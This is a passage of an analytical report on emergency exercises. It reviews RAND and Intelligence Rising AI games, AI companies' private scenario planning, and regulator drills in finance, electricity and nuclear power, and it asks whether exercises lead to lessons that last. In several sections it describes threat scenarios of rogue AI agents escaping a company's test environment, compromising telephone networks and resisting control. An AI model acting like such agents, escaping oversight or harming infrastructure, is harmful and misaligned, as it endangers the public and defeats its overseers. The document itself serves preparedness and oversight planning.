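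Players sometimes disagreed. In the rogue-AI games, some thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment the country would need for its recovery. They agreed only that the government should have a public message ready, but officials would first have to decide what it should ask people to do.

### How good is the evidence?

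The players' opinions are informed, but the games partly determined the topics of those opinions. In the rogue-AI game, the first briefing withheld the attacker's identity and the organisers asked the players to discuss who it might be, so it is not very surprising that the players then considered attribution important. If the game had named the attacker at the start but given contradictory estimates of the damage, it might have led to a report on the need for damage assessment.

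The notes have a similar effect. The notetakers looked for missing capabilities and playbooks, and inferred some from the discussion when nobody had asked for them outright. A report based on this template will almost certainly conclude that the country needs more of both. That conclusion may be true, but its recurrence in set after set supports it less than it seems to.

Donor influence is a less convincing explanation for the agreement. Several foundations that helped pay for the rogue-AI and loss-of-control games also fund work to reduce the risks of advanced AI, so they might welcome alarming results. But RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings. It also paid for the economic and societal conflict games from its own general funds, and those games led to much the same calls for visibility and playbooks.

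Players cannot always know, or say, what plans the government has. Players in the rogue-AI games said that the United States had not done the thinking needed for a response plan. But a former official may not know what colleagues have written since, and a serving official who knows of a secret plan cannot mention it to think-tank analysts. The remark shows that a group of well-connected people did not know of a plan, but it does not prove that no plan exists. Their not knowing is still worrying, because a plan that senior people have never heard of will not help them much on the first day of a crisis.

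The games also don't test whether what players want would work. For example, players in the rogue-AI games thought that rapid analysis of AI models might require partnerships with AI companies, because most of the experts work there. But no company took part, so nobody could say how many engineers one would lend, how soon, or whether its lawyers would let them show a model's weights to the government. A game with only government roles would also have missed the shortage of engineers in the constructed example of a stolen model.

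The games are much more useful for finding things that people have overlooked. In one of the four rogue-AI games, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials could not trust their usual means of communication. This matters even if only one group raises it, because nearly every other measure in the game depends on people being able to talk to each other. The contact lists that exercises produce have the same weakness, since a direct number is useless if an attacker controls the phone network. Running the same story with several groups makes it more likely that someone will notice such a problem.

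Smith and colleagues planned to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving players a quick way to identify the attacker. This would be an improvement, especially if RAND assigned the groups at random. If ten groups had the new capability and ten did not, and independent judges rated the decisions without knowing which groups had it, the results would provide some evidence of whether it helps. The evidence would be limited to decisions in a two-hour game, but a government considering spending heavily on attribution could still learn something from a few dozen more sessions.

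### Racing in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is about rivalry, whereas CISA's exercises were about cooperation and RAND's rogue-AI players all served the same president. Teams play the roles of governments and AI companies over several years of imagined development. They decide how fast to build more capable systems and whether to make agreements with one another. The designers wanted players to experience the choices that could lead to a good or a disastrous future.

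Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races between developers were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and their governments were hard to align. These problems are connected. For example, a government might ask a company to hold back a model for two months so that hospitals can repair a weakness the model has found. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the company loses customers by agreeing, and the hospitals may gain little because the competitor's model will find the same weakness. The request becomes much more reasonable if the government can make it to both companies at once.

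This is relevant to oversight because much of what an overseer wants from a developer takes time. An honest investigation of a near-miss, for example, may stop a training run for days. In a race, every such pause can put a company behind, and a company that pauses may suspect that its competitors don't. A tabletop exercise with only one developer would not reveal this pressure, since a company with no competitors in the scenario can pause without falling behind.

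The findings come from the recollections and judgement of facilitators who oversaw the games between 2020 and 2024. Their observations are valuable because they had seen far more of these games than anyone else. But some had also helped design the game, and the facilitators could easily have remembered mainly the sessions that fitted their ideas about racing. The evidence would be stronger if people who had not run the games counted how many of the 43 ended in a race.

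The results also depend on the rules, because the designer decides how much a team gains by being first and how much it risks by being careless. A designer who expects developers to race might write rules that reward racing, and players would then race because that is how to win. Unlike players, real executives can lose customers or go to prison, and they have to work with the same regulators for years, so a game could overstate how much they would race. But real executives also have shareholders and very large sums of money at stake, so a game could just as easily understate it.

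The events of 2026 do not settle the question. OpenAI may have been in a hurry when it let an evaluation continue despite warnings, but there is no direct evidence that competition was the reason. Rival developers cooperated over the threat to cryptography, but none of them risked losing a race by doing so. The game is probably most useful for showing which kinds of cooperation will be difficult, which could help exercise organisers decide what to ask developers first.

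### Exercises inside companies

Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been working through what might happen after the first major AI disaster. They think it will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. The cause could be a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's test environment, or a criminal who finds a new use for a model that anyone can buy. The executives expect the public and politicians to turn against the industry and its leaders personally.

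OpenAI confirmed that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and said it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Their opinion deserves some attention because they know more than most about what the models can do. However, an unnamed group of insiders is not a representative sample, and Curi does not give their reasons.

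The companies' planning seems to focus more on politics than on repairing the damage, since much of it concerns how to educate members of Congress before they legislate. OpenAI's statement is general enough to also cover technical exercises, such as practising how to shut down an agent. But the company gave no details, including who takes part, whether outsiders attend, or what it has changed as a result.

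Practising alone helps a company because engineers are more likely to admit that a shutdown tool does not work when no competitor or prosecutor is listening. A company also needs to know its own plan before it can compare it with anyone else's. A developer that has never timed its internal approvals, for example, would have to guess if a regulator asked how quickly it could send a notice.

An exercise that an AI developer holds privately leaves out most of the people the imagined disaster would affect. If a rogue agent shuts down a power grid, the grid operator decides which districts get electricity first, and the developer's executives can only guess what the operator will need from them. Two developers might also each decide that the safest response is to switch off their models at once. If hospitals and emergency services relied on one model and used the other as a backup, each shutdown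 would make the other more dangerous. Neither developer could learn this from a private exercise, even if its staff took part honestly.

### An exercise with all three groups

None of these exercises is known to have had developers, regulators and security agencies work through the same events. CISA's exercises appear to have come closest. RAND's games included officials from several departments, and its economic games included business leaders, but the players gave their own opinions or acted out a role. They did not bring their organisations' plans, so they had no plans to revise afterwards.

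Governments and companies may have held a fuller exercise without announcing it. They would have reason to keep it secret, because attackers could use a list of the weaknesses it exposed. They could still publish the date, the participating organisations and the number of corrective actions completed. Financial authorities, which have begun to include AI in their scenarios, have long published at least this much about some of their exercises.

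A regulator's presence would change what the other participants say, which is a reason to study the effect. In a repeat of CISA's first exercise, the facilitator could ask OpenAI when it would report a break-in to the FBI, then ask again with an official from New York's new reporting office in the room. If the answer changed from the second hour to the third day, the participants would learn that a regulator's presence can delay when a company says it would report, which no playbook from 2024 or game from 2025 could have shown.

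## How do finance, electricity and nuclear power rehearse with their regulators?

British financial firms, North American electricity companies and the operators of American nuclear plants all rehearse emergencies with their regulators, even though the regulators are watching how they perform. The consequences of a poor performance range from a private conversation with a central bank to the possible shutdown of a reactor.

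### A market crash in two rounds

In June 2023 the Bank of England launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario, a study of how a sudden shock would spread through British financial markets. The Bank had in mind the crisis of autumn 2022, when pension schemes and the funds that invest for them sold about £38 billion of gilts, or UK government bonds, in three weeks. Ordinary stress tests check whether each bank would survive a shock, so they could not have shown how these sales would affect everyone else. Computer models of the whole system can show such effects, but they have difficulty predicting what frightened people will do, so the Bank decided to ask market participants how they would respond.

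The exercise ran under the guidance of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which Parliament has given the job of finding and reducing risks to the financial system as a whole. Three regulators helped: the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises fund managers; and The Pensions Regulator. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. Together they accounted for over 60 per cent of trading in gilts, according to the Bank of England's final report (2024). The Bank stressed that it was not testing the strength of individual firms.

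The firms received the scenario in November 2023 as a day-by-day narrative with daily values for about 40 market prices and rates. In it, a geopolitical crisis drives up interest rates around the world for ten working days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, so gilt prices fall, and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 1.3 points. A medium-sized hedge fund fails. The firms had to start from their real holdings on 31 October 2023.

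In the first round, each fund, insurer and pension scheme calculated how the shock would affect it each day, and told the Bank what it would do in response and why. Banks stated how much they would lend these clients and how many bonds they would buy from them. Every firm also estimated the margin it would pay or receive. Margin is the cash or securities that one party to a trade hands over to protect the other against losses.

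The Bank then analysed the answers in ways that no participant could alone. It checked them, added them up by type of firm, and scaled the totals to allow for firms outside the exercise. It also compared answers from both sides of a relationship, such as the loans a fund expected from its bank and the loans that bank intended to make.

For the second round, the Bank and the other regulators met the firms, told them where their expectations seemed not to match, and asked why they would behave differently than in earlier crises. The Bank also made the scenario worse where the first answers suggested it would get worse. Corporate bonds fell further, and short-term loans and the contracts that banks use to protect themselves when they buy bonds became harder to get. When the firms reconsidered their actions, most banks cut the amount of corporate bonds they were willing to hold by at least 20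 per cent. A few kept to their plans or bought more, so the total fell only slightly, but the market now depended even more on three large buyers.

### Sensible plans that clashed

The most direct clash was over repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later. More than half of the participating fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some of their urgent needs. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have lent more. Banks would have renewed nearly all their existing loans but granted new ones to fewer than a fifth of their participating clients.

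During the scenario, the banks drew £20 billion from the Bank of England's lending facilities and could have lent more of it to funds. They refused mainly because a hedge fund had just failed and they did not know which client might be next. Refusing is prudent for one bank, but when nearly all of them do it, funds that planned to borrow have to sell assets instead. The refusals did limited damage in this scenario because few funds urgently needed the extra loans. In a crisis where more funds needed them, the same plans could cause much larger sales.

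A longer chain of sensible decisions led to trouble in corporate bonds. Many pension schemes invest in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowed money to match the schemes' future payments to pensioners. After 2022, regulators told these funds to hold larger reserves against a fall in gilts. In the scenario, the reserves worked, and gilts held up better than before. But the funds wanted to refill their reserves within days, so they asked the schemes for about £16.5 billion. The schemes raised much of this by withdrawing money from other funds, including corporate bond funds, which then had to sell some of their holdings.

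Insurers and banks were also selling. The Bank's figures for each group add up to about £7.5 billion of sell orders for the safer sterling corporate bonds, but banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion. About £1 billion of these bonds normally trades each day, and five banks accounted for 85 per cent of the willingness to buy. Other investors would have bought later at lower prices, but more slowly than the sellers needed. The Bank called the result a "jump to illiquidity", in which prices have to fall rapidly before anyone will buy. A safeguard that regulators had designed after an earlier crisis had helped to move the pressure into another market.

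Clearing houses and the firms that use them also disagreed about margin. The clearing houses expected to ask for relatively little extra initial margin, because their models already allowed for the crises of 2020 and 2022. The firms expected much larger demands, with a median estimate nine times the clearing house's own. They erred on the safe side, but firms that base their estimates on the last crisis could just as easily underestimate the demands of the next one.

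These results come from what firms said they would do, with no money at stake. The Bank acknowledges that managers might be more cautious about buying bonds in a real crisis, and that the large firms in the sample may not behave like small ones. The mismatches between firms' plans are probably more reliable than the totals. If a fund counts on a loan that its bank does not plan to make, their plans conflict whatever the exact size of the shock.

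The exercise's results also went out of date quickly. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market on the date the exercise used, but when the Bank published its report 13 months later, they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that the same shock in October 2024, together with a 10 per cent cut in banks' lending to hedge funds, could have led to up to £5 billion more in gilt sales, enough to more than double the total in the exercise and use up the banks' remaining willingness to buy.

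The exercise's results supported the case for a facility the Bank was already preparing, which would lend directly to insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds in a severe gilt crisis. Afterwards, the Pensions Regulator planned to improve its data on how schemes prepare for emergencies. The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* describes a second exercise, launched in December 2025, that covers private markets, where companies raise money without selling shares or bonds to the public. This exercise will reveal new problems, but it won't show whether the fund managers from the first one have stopped counting on loans they would not get. To find that out, the Bank would have to test the same firms with a similar shock.

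### From market crashes to cyberattacks

Financial firms also practise for computer failures. An early British exercise, Waking Shark II, brought together investment banks, financial authorities and government agencies in November 2013. According to Finextra's *Bank of England publishes report into cyber-resilience exercise*, it simulated a cyberattack on wholesale markets and tested communication among firms and between firms and the authorities. The organisers afterwards recommended that one industry body coordinate communications during an attack, and reminded firms to tell their regulators about serious incidents as soon as possible. AI oversight in 2026 is at roughly the same stage.

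The financial sector now has a regular programme of exercises. In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a joint group of financial firms and authorities, ran an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud computing provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Under the Bank's CBEST scheme, testers use intelligence about real attackers to try to break into a firm's systems. The Bank is updating the scheme to account for what attackers can do with AI.

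The Bank of England confirmed in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, the most capable models available. According to Business Quarter, the test will examine how individual firms and the sector as a whole respond to disruption and restore their services. In the same report, the Financial Policy Committee warned that AI is making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single AI agents and groups of them, and that firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and providers. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

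The test could cover both criminals who use AI to attack a bank and AI agents that the bank runs itself. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, models can help attackers turn a newly published software fix into a working attack within hours, because the fix reveals the weakness. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that regulators had not built their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a person approve every action is unlikely to be realistic.

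The two-round method of the market exercise would suit both dangers. When a bank finds an attacker in its payment system, it and other banks may sensibly disconnect from each other. A&O Shearman notes that steps such as cancelling passwords or taking systems offline can themselves interrupt important services. If ten banks submitted such plans, a supervisor reading them one at a time might approve all ten, even though together they would leave people without their wages. To find this out, the Bank would have to combine the responses and send the result back to the participants, as it did in 2023 and 2024.

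Financial authorities also have to coordinate their plans with one another. The Bank scheduled another exercise for December 2026 on how they would do this if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once. Without coordination, two regulators could demand reports from the same bank's engineers while a third told the public that the situation was under control. Finance ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) agreed in October to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*, a Japanese official said that the authorities would use the results to revise their manuals, and that private financial institutions might join some of the simulations.

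AI developers are absent from these plans. In July the Bank set up a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum for financial firms with access to advanced models, regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. Business Quarter mentions no developer among the participants, and the G7 official spoke only of financial institutions. Without the developer, a bank can practise switching off a model but can't find out how soon the developer could repair it. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wants more international cooperation, especially with China, to test models before and after release. British law may offer a more immediate way to involve developers. Since 2023 the Treasury has been able to put suppliers that are critical to the financial system under the financial regulators'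 oversight, and the developer of a widely used AI model could in principle be one of them.

### GridEx

A fault in one part of an electricity grid can spread to others within minutes, so a company's customers can lose power even if it runs its own equipment well. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded by making reliability standards compulsory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces these standards under the supervision of federal regulators, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

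NERC also runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which has organised an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. Participation is voluntary, but the standards require many companies to test their plans for cyber incidents at least every 15 months, and taking part in GridEx can satisfy that requirement. This probably encourages companies to join more than an appeal to public spirit would.

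The exercise has two parts. In the first, companies across the continent spend two days responding from their own workplaces to the same scenario of cyber and physical attacks. Planners at each company adapt it to their own equipment, so one control room might lose its data while another is told that someone has shot at a transformer. In the second, a separate tabletop exercise, chief executives and senior officials discuss decisions that go beyond any one company. These might include whose power to restore first, or how the energy secretary should use the emergency powers Congress granted in 2015 to order measures to protect the grid.

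GridEx grew from about 75 organisations in 2011 to more than 500 in 2019, when about 7,000 people took part. The eighth exercise took place in November 2025. A recurring concern is that the people who restore power rely on telephone and data networks, which also need power, so companies have looked for alternatives such as satellite phones.

The most useful result for AI may be an arrangement for sharing staff. After the third GridEx, in 2015, electricity companies set up a Cyber Mutual Assistance programme through which a company under attack can ask others for specialists. The exercise was not the only reason for the programme, since hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine that December. Electricity companies had also long sent repair crews to one another after storms, so adding computer experts was a fairly natural step. AI developers could make a similar agreement to share security engineers,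 though they would have to settle what a competitor's engineer may see.

NERC keeps the centre that runs GridEx organisationally separate from its enforcement staff. This should make companies more willing to discuss their mistakes with the centre, even though it belongs to their regulator. However, companies largely judge their own performance, and a planner who adapts the scenario can also make it easier. GridEx is therefore better evidence of what the industry thinks it needs to fix than of how well a particular company would cope.

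### Nuclear plants and the 15-minute call

American nuclear operators have much less freedom to judge themselves. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and officials deciding whether to evacuate people received confused information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted new emergency rules in 1980. It will not license a reactor to operate unless it finds "reasonable assurance" that the operator and the authorities can protect the public in an emergency.

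Each US nuclear plant has to hold a large exercise every two years with state and local authorities. The operator writes the scenario and sends it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for review. Control-room staff respond to simulated instrument readings, while officials open their emergency centres and decide whether people within about ten miles should leave or stay indoors. NRC inspectors assess the operator, and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, evaluates the state and local response. The NRC relies on FEMA's judgement when it decides whether the emergency plans for the surrounding area are adequate.

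The operator of a nuclear plant agrees beforehand with state and local officials which readings or events place an incident in each of four emergency levels, and the NRC approves these thresholds. Once the evidence shows that the plant has crossed a threshold, the operator has 15 minutes to declare the emergency and another 15 to notify the state and local authorities, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. OpenAI, by comparison, took weeks to report the Medicare break-in after recording it. Much of the difference in speed comes from having decided in advance what counts as enough evidence to call, though a reactor also has far better instruments than a developer has for its agents.

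The NRC calculates how often each operator classifies emergencies, notifies the authorities and recommends protective measures correctly and on time. An operator whose rate falls below 90 per cent over two years can expect more inspection. When FEMA finds a failure serious enough to put the public's protection in doubt, the responsible authorities must correct it within 120 days, usually by repeating that part of the exercise. If the NRC concludes that preparedness is inadequate and nobody corrects the problems within four months, it decides whether to shut down the reactor.

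An operator can therefore suffer because a county's staff performed badly, which gives it a strong reason to help pay for the county's equipment and training. This dependence on the county also gives opponents of a plant some leverage. Suffolk County in New York decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant and refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant's owner held an exercise in 1986 without the county or the state, and an NRC licensing board later found fundamental flaws in its plan. The company won a full licence in 1989, but only after agreeing with the state to close the plant, which never went into commercial service.

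Operators know the date of each exercise in advance and design the scenario themselves, so a high score shows that staff can follow a procedure they have practised. It doesn't prove that an evacuation would go well on a winter night. The United States has had few chances to see how a real evacuation would go, because no American plant has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979. The NRC also oversees mock attacks on plants, and the choice of attackers once created a conflict of interest.

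### What AI shares with these industries

AI resembles these industries in several ways. A small number of companies provide services that many others depend on. They compete with one another, have secrets to protect and share suppliers, and a failure at one can injure outsiders or lead governments to restrict them all.

The exercises differ mostly in the institutions around them. The table compares the three industries with American oversight of AI as of December 2026.

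| Condition | UK finance | North American electricity | US nuclear power | AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over participants | Regulators supervise most types of firm involved | Fines for breaking grid standards | The NRC can shut a reactor | No federal licence; state fines under narrow laws |
| Agreed standards | Binding rules on reserves and on disruption to services | Compulsory standards since 2007 | Emergency levels and notification rules since 1980 | Voluntary federal practices published in October 2026 |
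| Data | Detailed reports on holdings and borrowing | Compulsory reports of major disturbances | Regular performance figures for every plant | Compulsory state reports of a few kinds of incident |
| Repetition | A second market exercise and recurring cyber exercises | Every two years | Every two years | No known regular series with developers and regulators |

Legal power seems to matter less for getting companies to join an exercise than for getting them to fix the problems it reveals. GridEx is voluntary, and hundreds of organisations have joined it. CISA's 2024 exercises attracted AI companies that it could not compel to attend. But if the Bank of England finds that an insurer's plan depends on a loan the insurer won't get, the insurer's supervisor can demand a better plan. If an exercise showed that an American developer needed 12 days to confirm a break-in, CISA could only recommend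 that the developer hire more people.

The lack of data would be a greater obstacle to copying the Bank's method. The Bank could add up the firms' intended sales because everyone measures bonds in pounds and knows who owns them. Doing the same for AI would require knowing which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on each model, what they would use if it stopped, and how much spare computing capacity the other developers have. No regulator is known to have this information. An organiser could start with one sector, asking 20 hospitals what they would do if a particular model were unavailable for three days, then asking the developers of the alternatives whether they could take on the extra demand.

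Confidentiality would also be harder to preserve with so few AI developers. The Bank removed the scales from some of its charts so that readers could not identify individual firms, and with about 50 participants, the totals hid much of the detail about each one. The organiser of an AI exercise might have to give each developer its own results privately and publish little more than the type of mismatch it had found.

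Settled standards are useful, but the nuclear industry began its exercises without them, soon after the accident that exposed the lack of exercises, and regulators have revised the rules several times since. AI researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous, so a threshold based on such a measurement would be hard to agree on. An agent that runs commands on somebody else's server is much easier to recognise, so developers and agencies could start with that event and practise the call every six months.

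## Do the lessons of exercises reach plans and practice?

A developer and an agency that practise a call every six months will keep reaching the same unwatched mailbox unless somebody fixes the problem. No organiser of an AI exercise is known to have published a list of corrective actions with completion dates, so the evidence on whether lessons last comes from other emergencies, mainly epidemics and hurricanes.

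Evaluations of these exercises can measure four results: whether participants liked the exercise, whether they learned something, whether their organisations revised their plans, and whether they respond better in a real emergency. Each of the first three can happen without the next. A nurse may learn a safer evacuation route that her hospital never adds to its plan, or the hospital may add it but staff may be unable to use it during a flood because nobody on the night shift has the key to the gate.

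### What researchers have measured

Satisfaction is the easiest result to measure, and it is usually high. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that, after tabletop exercises on a respiratory pandemic, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but they had no emergency to check this against.

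Participants rate exercises less favorably when asked more specific questions. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Participants gave these exercises their lowest ratings for identifying key gaps. It seems more likely that the exercises were too easy or too general to expose gaps than that the countries had few.

Measuring knowledge takes more effort. One well-designed study (So, 2019) examined a virtual tabletop exercise on emergency care for children. Participants answered surveys before and after the exercise and again one and six months later, while independent evaluators observed. This design can show whether people remember what they learned, but not whether their hospitals changed anything.

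Most studies are narrower. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, found 15 articles. Ten each described and evaluated a single exercise, three covered several exercises, and two dealt with evaluation methods. One of those two was a scoping review, which maps a field without necessarily combining its results. It drew on 64 studies and reported trends and gaps in how people evaluate exercises.

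*Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* also found few relevant studies. It started with 5,578 documents, reviewed 123 articles in full and kept ten that reported an evaluation of a health exercise. Those ten yielded 203 components of evaluation, some of which overlapped. With so little agreement on what to measure, the results would be difficult to combine even if there were many more studies.

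The reviews contain little about whether organisations revise their plans after exercises. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* notes a lack of consensus on how organisations should use after-action reports. An evaluator whose contract ends with the exercise also has no reason to check a year later whether the plan has changed.

Evidence from real emergencies is also thin. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* reports that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002. There were many anecdotes about better responses but little systematic data for comparing programmes, partly because large emergencies are rare. The most encouraging reports come from countries that had exercised together before the 2009 swine flu pandemic and said this had improved their response. But they were assessing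 their own performance, and governments that take part in regional exercises may already have better laboratories and closer relations with their neighbours.

Official inquiries can trace what happened to lessons in more detail, because they can obtain internal documents and question the people responsible. They usually follow disasters, so they give a gloomier picture than a random sample of exercises would.

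### Hurricane Pam

Hurricane Georges nearly hit New Orleans in 1998, and Louisiana asked FEMA in August 2000 to pay for a plan for such a storm. FEMA approved most of the money in 2004, and the state had to spend it by the end of September that year. Emergency planners normally write a plan and then test it, but the Louisiana planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they designed an exercise from which to write the plan, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina.

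In July 2004, more than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five voluntary agencies met. In their scenario, a slow Category 3 hurricane flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 in need of evacuation after the storm. Within two weeks of the meetings, the contractor, IEM, had turned the participants' notes into a 120-page draft. The participants were writing the joint plan themselves, which made this a fairly pure case of plan integration.

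FEMA thought the original 14-topic proposal was too expensive, so state officials dropped six topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the Senate that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Susan Collins blamed the funding shortfall for the omission and said that the planners had also made the storm less severe. Both explanations can be true, because officials who have to cut something will naturally choose a subject that others have studied.

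A follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, which delayed the next workshop until late July 2005. That sum was about 1 per cent of the more than $1.5 million the agency had committed to the project by late August 2005. The Senate report also faults Louisiana, which could have considered paying the $15,000 itself.

The July 2005 workshop took place a month before Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August. Participants considered their plans for distributing supplies complete but estimated that transport planning was less than 10 per cent done. A New Orleans official said that the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The participants then agreed that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived.

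| Task | State of planning in late August 2005 | What happened in Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | Draft plan | Crews moved thousands of people to dry ground |
| Medical screening | Draft plan, updated after a workshop on 23–24 August | Crews took some of the rescued to two of the three planned sites |
| Buses after the storm | Hasty draft, delivered on 27 August | No level of government had arranged the buses |
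| Patients trapped in hospitals | Problem identified, no solution | Officials had no finished plan for moving them |

Two people credited Pam with improving the response, but neither was a neutral witness. In *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006), the head of IEM testified that the unfinished plan had helped to save lives, but her company had run the exercise and written up the plan. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former response director, also thought the response would have gone worse without Pam, but he had helped to secure its funding.

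What officials did at the time is better evidence, because they were trying to use the plan before anyone had a reason to defend it. Two days before the storm arrived, FEMA staff compared the forecast with Pam's predictions and made copies of the plan. The federal coordinator for Louisiana placed IEM's planners in the operations centres. The night manager at the federal centre read the plan on 28 August and found tasks that federal agencies had not yet addressed.

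Crews would surely have rescued people from flooded houses without the Pam exercise, but it probably contributed the next step, a place to take survivors for medical screening. The planning was least complete for almost exactly the stage in between, moving survivors from dry ground to screening. There were no buses to take them, so crews left many survivors without food or water, some for days.

### Exercise Cygnus

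The British government had a more complete exercise to learn from than Louisiana did, and more than three years to learn from it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) lists 13 key exercises between 2003 and 2018 and highlights Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016. Over three days, more than 950 representatives of government departments, health services, local bodies and prisons responded to a simulated flu pandemic in its seventh week. In the scenario, the virus had infected up to half the population and would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

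The organisers drew four main conclusions and 22 detailed lessons. They found that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals and social care lacked the staff and other resources to cope with a surge, and organisations had planned separately. One lesson was that social care would need a great deal of support if hospitals moved patients there to free beds, as planned.

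Ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 but did not mention the main conclusion of Cygnus. They agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways to control transmission. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, set up the next month, left all three out of its work plan.

The board intended to finish everything by early 2018. In April 2018, ministers reported that there was still "more to do" and promised another update in early 2019. The ministerial committee above the board did not meet after February 2017, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading.

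In June 2020 officials matched the 22 lessons to work by the board, to a separate preparedness programme and to the organisations' ordinary business, in a document later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Such a list can overstate progress, because a lesson may be matched to a project that nobody has finished. Some of the work did prove useful, such as the board's draft pandemic flu bill, which the government drew on when it wrote the Coronavirus Act in March 2020.

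Reviewing the whole series of exercises, the inquiry found that officials had concentrated on holding them and writing reports, which "became an end in themselves". It also found that organisations had recorded many lessons and then ignored or forgotten them.

Britain would still have been poorly prepared for Covid-19 if it had implemented all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. More capacity in social care would have helped, but the exercise began too late in its simulated pandemic for participants to practise stopping the spread. No British exercise before 2020 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

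### Where lessons get lost

Many tasks involved several organisations but had nobody in charge. In 2017 Public Health England found that at least five kinds of organisation, including the Border Force, local authorities and the NHS, had health duties at the British border, and that no document described how they should work together. The agency wrote down their roles. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme of emergency plans and exercises at ports, but it was unfinished when the pandemic arrived. The missing buses in New Orleans were a similar failure. Local, state and federal officials all knew the city needed them, but each level of government could reasonably think another would provide them.

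A lack of money can also mean that nobody has taken responsibility for the work. FEMA could presumably have found $15,000 if someone senior had considered the workshop urgent, and the state could have paid instead. Hurricanes were not a priority. Only two of more than 200 American homeland security exercises in 2004 were hurricane drills, according to PBS (2006). In Britain, staff time was short. In August 2017 the official responsible for civil emergencies warned that the health department had not committed enough resources to the readiness board's programme. The department had also paused research on quarantine in East Asia while it prioritised its workload.

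The damage from staff turnover is harder to see. Participants in Cygnus relied on memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting their plans, which works only as long as the people who remember are still there. Both ministers who signed the April 2018 update had left their posts by August 2019. A lesson that depends on one person's enthusiasm may not be acted on until another disaster. At FEMA, one director supported a New Orleans plan in 2001, but the main exercise took place under his successor, who became interested in catastrophes only after the Asian tsunami of December 2004.

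Secrecy kept lessons from people who would have acted on them. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus. Local government's national association obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020. Its chief executive said it did not hear of Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise on the coronavirus disease MERS, until 2022, and that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning. Private care home providers could not learn from the Cygnus report either, although the government was counting on social care to take patients from hospitals.

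The government could have published the findings after removing any sensitive details. An attacker might exploit some of them, but disclosing a shortage of care home beds would hardly help a virus spread. Keeping the findings secret also prevented outsiders from asking ministers why the work had stopped.

Lessons are also lost when a scenario is too narrow to produce them. Alice dealt with a dangerous coronavirus on a small scale, and Cygnus with flu on a national scale. According to the inquiry, nobody in the health department or Public Health England asked how Britain might stop a new disease as dangerous as the first and as widespread as the second. Asking would have taken little time or money. Experts on health inequality also examined material from 12 British exercises and found no mention of vulnerable people's particular needs.

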